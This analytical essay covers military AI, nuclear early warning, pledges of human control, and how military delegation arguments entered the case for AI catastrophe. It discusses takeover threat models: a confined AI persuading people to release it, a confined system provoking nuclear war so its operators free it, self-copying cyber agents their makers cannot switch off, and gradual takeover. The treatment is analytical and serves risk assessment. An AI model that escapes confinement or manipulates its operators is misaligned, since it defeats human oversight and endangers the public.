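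If conventional strikes destroy 10% of a country's remaining mobile nuclear launchers each day, the country loses half of them in about six and a half days. If AI-assisted targeting lets the attacker destroy 10% an hour instead, the country loses half in about six and a half hours. That is still long enough for a person to decide whether to launch, but leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces on the first day may not want to rely on having that much time.

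Both policies leave the decision to humans. Under pre-delegation, more people can order a launch. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the 1950s, in case an attack cut them off from him. Under launch on warning, the president still gives the order, but he relies on sensor data that he has little time to check, much as the Patriot crews did. The danger in both cases is that somebody launches before anyone discovers a mistake. Horowitz adds that time pressure favours quick, intuitive judgement over careful reasoning.

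He also questions this route, arguing that a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence because nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war, often at short notice. He acknowledges that this argument is weaker because some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Destroying a radar to win an air battle could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

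### Horowitz on both sides of the debate

Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, defines strategic stability as a situation in which countries feel no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose to. Besides the speed of conventional war, he discusses three ways AI might undermine this stability and gives reasons to doubt each.

The first concerns early warning. A military that trusted its software completely might remove the watch officers, leaving no one to question an alarm as Petrov did. Or it might keep them, but they might believe whatever the software reported. Horowitz doubts that a military would automate such a dangerous task, because of the same concerns about reliability and control that he raised in 2019.

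Faster detection could give a president more time to decide. If software confirmed a launch three minutes sooner, a president with ten minutes would have thirteen, and could wait for another sensor. Software could also help well before a launch, by connecting pieces of intelligence sooner. O'Brien describes how, in 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to invade an island that probably already held nuclear warheads.

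The second concerns surveillance. Drones might follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and undersea sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow waters. A country that feared losing its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, might then feel pressure to strike first. Horowitz doubts that the tracking would work well enough. An attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 13 km in 20 minutes. Small underwater drones have little power and cannot easily communicate. These technical objections are strong, but a nervous government may still act on its fears about what a rival can do.

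The third concerns uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Poseidon might in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years with nobody aboard to handle a malfunction, though experts disagree about whether a usable version exists. Such vehicles could make retaliation more certain for a country with few weapons. Horowitz thinks most countries would still be reluctant to give up control over them, but he admits that Russia is a large exception.

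### Overconfidence, distrust and second-strike capability

Horowitz thinks both sides could be right at different times, because trust in a technology rarely matches its quality. He describes three stages:

- At first, people trust it too much and stop looking for its errors. This is when he thinks AI is most likely to undermine stability.
- After accidents or disappointments, they trust it too little, even though it has improved. A leader might then ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm.
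- With experience, their trust comes to match how well it works.

The evidence for the first stage includes experiments by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also cites the Patriot shootdowns and the Air France crash of 2009. The crash is a poor example, because the autopilot had disconnected before the pilots stalled the aircraft. For the second stage, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better rifles were available.

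The stages do not give a timetable. Horowitz accepts that some technologies skip the early hype and that accidents can send a military back a stage. Nuclear early warning also offers little of the experience that the third stage requires, since officers can practise on simulated attacks but never on a real one. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust might help protect against believing a false alarm there.

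Horowitz mainly argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes may accept the risk of error. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

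Lowther and McGiffin's argument fits this thesis, since they wanted automation because they doubted that American retaliation was assured. Russia fits less well. It has submarines, mobile missiles and one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has reportedly kept Perimeter and is developing Poseidon. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about a second strike. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test his claims.

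If the thesis is right, a strong state can endanger itself by getting better at finding its rival's weapons. The rival loses confidence, automates more of its response, and becomes more likely to launch by mistake.

Horowitz thinks the type of government matters too. Dictators often distrust their own officers and might use automation to reduce the number of people who could disobey a launch order. Such a ruler could see an officer like Petrov, whose judgement might prevent a war, as a problem.

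### Promises of human control

According to Horowitz's summary, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In its nuclear policy that year, the Pentagon promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise beyond the launch to early warning.

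The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 was narrower. It affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's own summary included a similar statement. A state could keep that promise while using software to detect an attack, assess it and recommend the response, and it could also adopt launch on warning.

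Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 similarly states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of keeping a human in the loop. In September 2026 Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, who wrote the section, asked Donald Trump to seek the same commitment from Xi, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*.

In November, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a report that the United States, China and Russia were seeking an agreement on AI in the nuclear sphere. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the declaration they issued, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and did not mention AI.

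US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 statement, but it appeared in no written document from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

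Wider agreements have been harder to reach. A UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia voted against the resolution, and so did the United States, Britain and France, despite their promise in 2022. The votes don't prove that those three have abandoned the promise, because it also called nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 2026, proposals for human control at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews reported that negotiators later dropped the language on AI, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. The conference ended without an agreed document. On 4 December, 75 countries that have committed to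 abolishing nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He hopes for a wider agreement, but expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to sign. Those states may also be the most tempted to automate.

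Governments that do sign may mean different things by human control. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University urged the United States and China to agree on a definition, so that neither could use the same words to justify a different level of autonomy. Without a shared definition, a government could count even a leader's two-minute approval of a computer's recommendation as human control.

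## How the military argument entered the case for AI catastrophe

The sixth premise is that the pressure to delegate will also apply to AI with much broader abilities than a weapon's. This matters to people who worry about AI catastrophe because it answers the common objection that a dangerous AI system can do little harm if its makers confine it, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection and checking everything it produces. The usual reply to this objection was that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape by persuading someone to let it out or by finding a flaw in the security.

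Kaj Sotala's 2016 blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* argues that even perfect confinement only protects people from AI systems whose owners use it, and that some owners will have reasons to let their systems act freely. He gives militaries as one example.

Suppose 20 groups have built dangerous systems, and each is 95% likely to keep its own confined. These figures are invented. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all of them keep their systems confined is

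0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A safeguard that nearly every owner uses would then probably still fail somewhere. With only three groups, there is an 86% chance that all three use it, so Sotala's reply becomes stronger as the technology spreads.

### From an Air Force plan to a post on AI risk

The phrase "on the loop" probably reached Sotala through people who studied the ethics of robots. *Path to Autonomy*, a 2009 post on the blog Moral Machines, quoted the US Air Force's forecast that humans would increasingly be on the loop. The blog shares its name with a book published that year by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen. The post expressed unease about the change from "in" to "on", which seemed to confirm the British roboticist Noel Sharkey's earlier observation that the human role in military decisions was becoming vanishingly small.

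Wallach joined the weapons debate the following year at a workshop in Berlin, according to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014). The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey, Altmann and Sparrow had helped to found, organised the workshop. In 2012 Wallach and Allen published *Framing robot arms control*, which Sotala relied on for his account of American plans. According to Sotala, they noted that the US military was seeking to move eventually from operators in the loop to operators on the loop. Sotala does not name the document behind that statement, but it was probably the Air Force's plan, which Wallach knew because he had posted a link to it on the blog.

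If the Air Force's plan was the source, its meaning changed. The plan made lethal autonomy depend on a decision that political and military leaders had not yet made, whereas Sotala describes the military as already seeking such autonomy. He also left out Directive 3000.09, which had been American policy for more than three years. Both omissions make the United States look more committed than it was, but they barely weaken his conclusion, which requires only that some owners release their systems.

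Sotala cited Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which reports that operators of missile defences have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. He accepted that such systems are better described as automatic than autonomous, but used them to show how little oversight remains when decisions have to be fast.

Sotala also borrowed an example from Wallach and Allen about robots that locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, they are in a sense carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would merely remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger. Sotala used this to illustrate another danger, that an AI system might stay confined but end up in control because people always follow its advice, which officials might do to avoid blame if something went wrong. Sparrow and Henschke's minotaurs are a later version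 of the same idea. The sniper example overstates the robot's control, though, because a soldier who knows where a shot came from can still see a child at the window and hold his fire.

Much of the military argument is missing from the post. Sotala did not claim that faster decisions win battles, and he did not mention flash war or any other escalation between automated forces. The competitive pressure he described comes mainly from business. He argued that a company that keeps people in charge will probably lose to rivals run by AI, so each company will want its systems to be more capable of acting alone than its competitors' systems. He also saw this trend towards autonomy in the military, but he used the weapons debate as evidence of the trend rather than to explain it, and his list of reasons for releasing an AI system would have been the same without it.

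Sotala also considered a commercial version of the main objection, that large, established companies might hold back because a malfunction could cost them a great deal. Horowitz later made a similar argument about militaries. Sotala expected start-ups to take the risk instead. He pointed to automated trading, in which firms trust programs with enormous sums even though a software glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. The example should encourage reckless firms less than he suggests, because the loss nearly destroyed Knight, and another trading company took it over the following year. But competition removes reckless firms only after they have failed, which would be too late if the failure were a catastrophe.

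### The survey and the later chapter

The post reworked parts of a longer academic survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). Sotala had announced the first version of the survey in 2013. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of tasks, including new ones.

When Sotala and Yampolskiy explain in their survey why most work will be automated, they present the military as a buyer that wants to save money. They cite a report by the Air Force's chief scientist that called for more autonomy and named reduced manpower as the greatest opportunity for cutting costs. They add that in 2000 Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015.

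Goals for fielding unmanned vehicles are weak evidence that machines will take over decisions. An unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground, and the Army missed the goal for ground vehicles by a wide margin. Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, wanted more autonomy but doubted that humans would soon leave military targeting, and he evidently saw no contradiction between these views.

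The survey also cites the stock-market crash of 2010, which later became Scharre's analogy for flash war. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the crash, along with deaths caused by malfunctioning automatic defence systems, to show that machines can do harm before a supervisor has time to react. They argued that as machines become more autonomous, people will have fewer chances to intervene and will have to rely on the machines to choose well. Their argument concerns a single system and its supervisor rather than flash war. In a footnote, they said they had left out most work on the ethics of military machines because making a system safe for the battlefield is a constrained special case.

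The arms race that Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed in their survey was a race to build AGI. They reported the economist James Miller's argument that secret programmes would be so easy to run that most countries might violate a treaty. In his view, the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, because each will expect somebody else to take them first. This closely resembles the fourth premise, but a country could rush to build AGI and still keep the result confined. Sotala and Yampolskiy connected the two issues by arguing that a freely acting AGI could serve its makers better than a restricted one, so it is unlikely that everyone will restrict theirs.

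Sotala developed the idea in a chapter published in 2018. In his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he lists five reasons for releasing an AI system: economic or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical beliefs, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. Military competition is not listed separately and presumably falls under the first.

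In the 2016 post, Sotala also gave a military example of desperation, taken from Miller, in which someone on the losing side of a war frees a dangerous system in the hope that it will save him. Suppose a ruler thinks he has a 1% chance of surviving defeat, and that releasing the system would raise this to 5% but carry a 50% chance of killing everyone. If he cares only about his own survival, he should release it.

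*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, describes a scenario in which a confined AI system provokes a nuclear war so that its operators will release it to help them. The operators would be tempted to release it because they expected to lose, which makes this case more like Horowitz's view of nuclear automation than like the race for speed. A system that could provoke such a war would already have a great deal of influence over the outside world, so its confinement would have partly failed before anyone released it.

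### Automated war as the catastrophe

Sotala used weapons to show how people might free an AI system from human control, which could later lead to catastrophe. Others have asked whether automated war could itself be the catastrophe, even if nobody ever builds AGI.

Turchin and Denkenberger list several ways military AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as human extinction or the end of civilisation. An arms race in drone swarms might lead to an accidental global war, a mistaken command might turn a large robot army against people, or an AI system that managed nuclear deterrence might fail. They think swarms of small killer drones are more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

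Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, using a lower threshold of one million deaths across several regions. They started from an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. If a small killer drone cost $100, half of all attacks succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. At the same rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million.

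A large state could easily afford that, so the obstacles are production, delivery and motive. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's militaries would buy only about 82,000 drones over the following decade, but that forecast predates the mass use of small drones in Ukraine. They also note that civilians bought about five million drones in 2020, so production may be less of an obstacle than the military figure suggests. Their point about motive is stronger. A nuclear-armed state that wanted to kill a million people would probably use its nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues considered the effect of AI on nuclear war a much greater danger than autonomous weapons alone.

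They also found that researchers on global catastrophe had paid relatively little attention to military AI. Most had concentrated on advanced systems developed outside the armed forces, which helps explain why Sotala's work includes so little of the weapons debate.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined the two ideas in a 2023 overview of AI risks. They argued that military competition could make AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so that losing control of AI would kill more people. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) criticize the overview for offering only a high-level conjecture about how people would lose control, and propose a more specific route through cyberwarfare.

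A drone that escapes its operators' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar compare this loss of control to an industrial accident. A program that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself has no such limit, and if it copied itself to other computers, its makers might not be able to switch it off. Dubber and Lazar argue that this would not require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

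Dubber and Lazar expect states to build these agents because being able to cut off a rival's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful threat. They also think a small state without nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Rivalry would then push states to deploy the agents before testing them fully. This is the fourth premise applied to software with wide freedom to act, and it is the best link between the weapons debate and the fear of losing control of AI. But the argument depends little on speed, since the agents are meant to threaten a rival or to survive an attack.

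The route is plausible, but Dubber and Lazar do not show that the damage would be catastrophic. They answer the objection that AI agents are too unreliable to work alone by arguing that computer networks are more orderly than a battlefield, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. The affected organisations recovered from those attacks, though an agent that adapted to its defenders could be harder to remove. A cyber dead hand would also need access to a rival's networks before the war, and the rival might discover that access and remove it.

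In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent. They thought the technology was weakest at planning a whole operation autonomously, but expected this to improve as AI learned to complete longer tasks. They doubted that a ban would help, partly because a state's methods of attack would become useless once inspectors saw them.

These writers also define catastrophe differently. Dubber and Lazar's definition starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, while Sotala sets the threshold at ten million deaths. A cyberattack that killed half a million people would meet Dubber and Lazar's definition, but not those of Sotala, Maas and colleagues, or Turchin and Denkenberger. Their scenarios therefore can't simply be added together as evidence for one conclusion.

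### Authority over a weapon and autonomy in the wider sense

Sotala's military example works only if evidence about weapons also applies to general AI. Much of it does not, because authority to fire is a very limited kind of freedom. Phalanx can shoot down a missile without asking anyone, but it cannot earn money, copy itself, persuade anybody or decide to do a different job. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems capable of engaging targets without an operator, but that capability alone does not amount to the autonomy that the catastrophe case requires.

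The case for AI catastrophe requires a system that can act widely enough to gain power, has some reason to use it against people's interests, and can avoid being corrected. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that even a self-driving car has goals, subgoals and a model of its own place in the world. They call this limited agency and warn that it could make a self-targeting weapon dangerous. Such a weapon might attack the wrong people, but it would have no reason to gain power by acquiring money or copying itself.

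A commander can also limit a weapon's authority to one mission or withdraw it altogether, so the authority is usually temporary. Limiting or withdrawing it may do little for people the weapon has already fired at.

Jamming is a major reason for delegating decisions to machines in Ukraine, and it shows how different the two kinds of autonomy can be. A drone that has lost its link may have to choose whom to attack without a human, but it also cannot reach any other computer, so it is almost perfectly confined in the sense used in the debate about AI risk.

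Reaction time is also a poor reason to let a general AI system act without human approval. A gun has to fire within seconds, but a system that plans a campaign or runs a company can usually wait ten minutes for a signature. A shortage of staff is the most ordinary reason for military delegation and the one that applies best to general AI. It doesn't depend on war or on machines being faster than people. Like the operator of a large swarm, a company with thousands of AI agents would have too few people to review every action, and would be tempted to stop requiring approval for each one.

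The step from narrow to general AI might not require a new decision either. Sotala describes a "gradual takeover" in which companies, governments and individuals hand tasks to narrow systems, and later upgrades make some of those systems general. By then too much depends on them for anyone to take the authority back. The early delegation matters here because people who would never give an unfamiliar AI system control of an organisation might let a system that already had control keep it after an upgrade.

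Claude's use in American targeting resembles the beginning of this. But if people do make the final decisions, the case is closer to Sotala's scenario of a confined system whose advice people follow. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also partly fits his prediction, because a customer pressed a cautious developer to remove restrictions. However, the Pentagon asked to decide for itself how to use the model, which is a much smaller step than letting the model decide what to do.

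Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the distinction between authority and autonomy. Sotala notes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. An AI system with that authority could cause a catastrophe through a single error, even if it had no wider freedom and no aims of its own. The catastrophe would then be an automated war rather than a general AI gaining its freedom.

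### Adding up the routes

Sotala called his argument disjunctive because he claimed that catastrophe could come by any of several routes. He was answering critics who said the case for AI risk depended on a long chain of unlikely events. He concluded that blocking one route is not enough and that all of them need attention.

Suppose there are three routes by which an AI system might be released, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

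1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

If they are fully correlated, so that the same circumstances would lead to all three or to none, the chance is only 10%. In the series' previous post, Sotala (2016) stressed that his four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans were not mutually exclusive. More than one can therefore happen, but they may still be correlated.

Military and commercial pressure are unlikely to be independent, because both come from fear of losing to a less cautious rival. Sotala discussed them under the same heading, so he did not count them as two separate routes. Counting them separately would overestimate the total risk.

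A model with a shared cause gives a result between the two extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of intense competition, in which case each of the three routes has a 42% chance. Without such competition, each has a 2% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, since

(0.2 × 0.42) + (0.8 × 0.02) = 0.10.

But the chance that at least one happens is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.58³) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.98³) ≈ 21%.

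The model also affects which remedy works best. Blocking one route completely lowers the total from 21% to about 16%, but preventing the intense competition lowers it to about 6%. Sotala is right that closing a single route leaves the others open, but removing their shared cause can reduce the danger from all of them.

It may be hard to find one measure that eases both military and commercial competition. A government can require every company in its country to keep certain systems confined, and punish those that don't, but nobody can do the same to states. A law could therefore ease competition between domestic companies without easing it between armies. It might even exempt the country's own army, which the government is trying to strengthen.

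Releasing an AI system is also only one step towards a catastrophe. The system must then act against people's interests and become powerful enough to do great harm. If these steps have chances of 50% and 20%, a 21% chance of release gives

0.21 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 2%.

Even if release were certain, the total probability would be only 10%. Finding more routes to release therefore can't make up for weak arguments about the later steps. Sotala offers alternatives for some of those steps too, but a catastrophe by this path still requires every step to happen.

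Correlation between steps can raise the total, whereas correlation between routes can lower it. An owner who releases a system to win a competition will probably also give it resources. A company might give it money and staff, while a military might give it weapons and access to an enemy's networks. If these resources raised the chance of the system becoming powerful enough to do great harm, from 20% to 40%, the total would double to about 4%.
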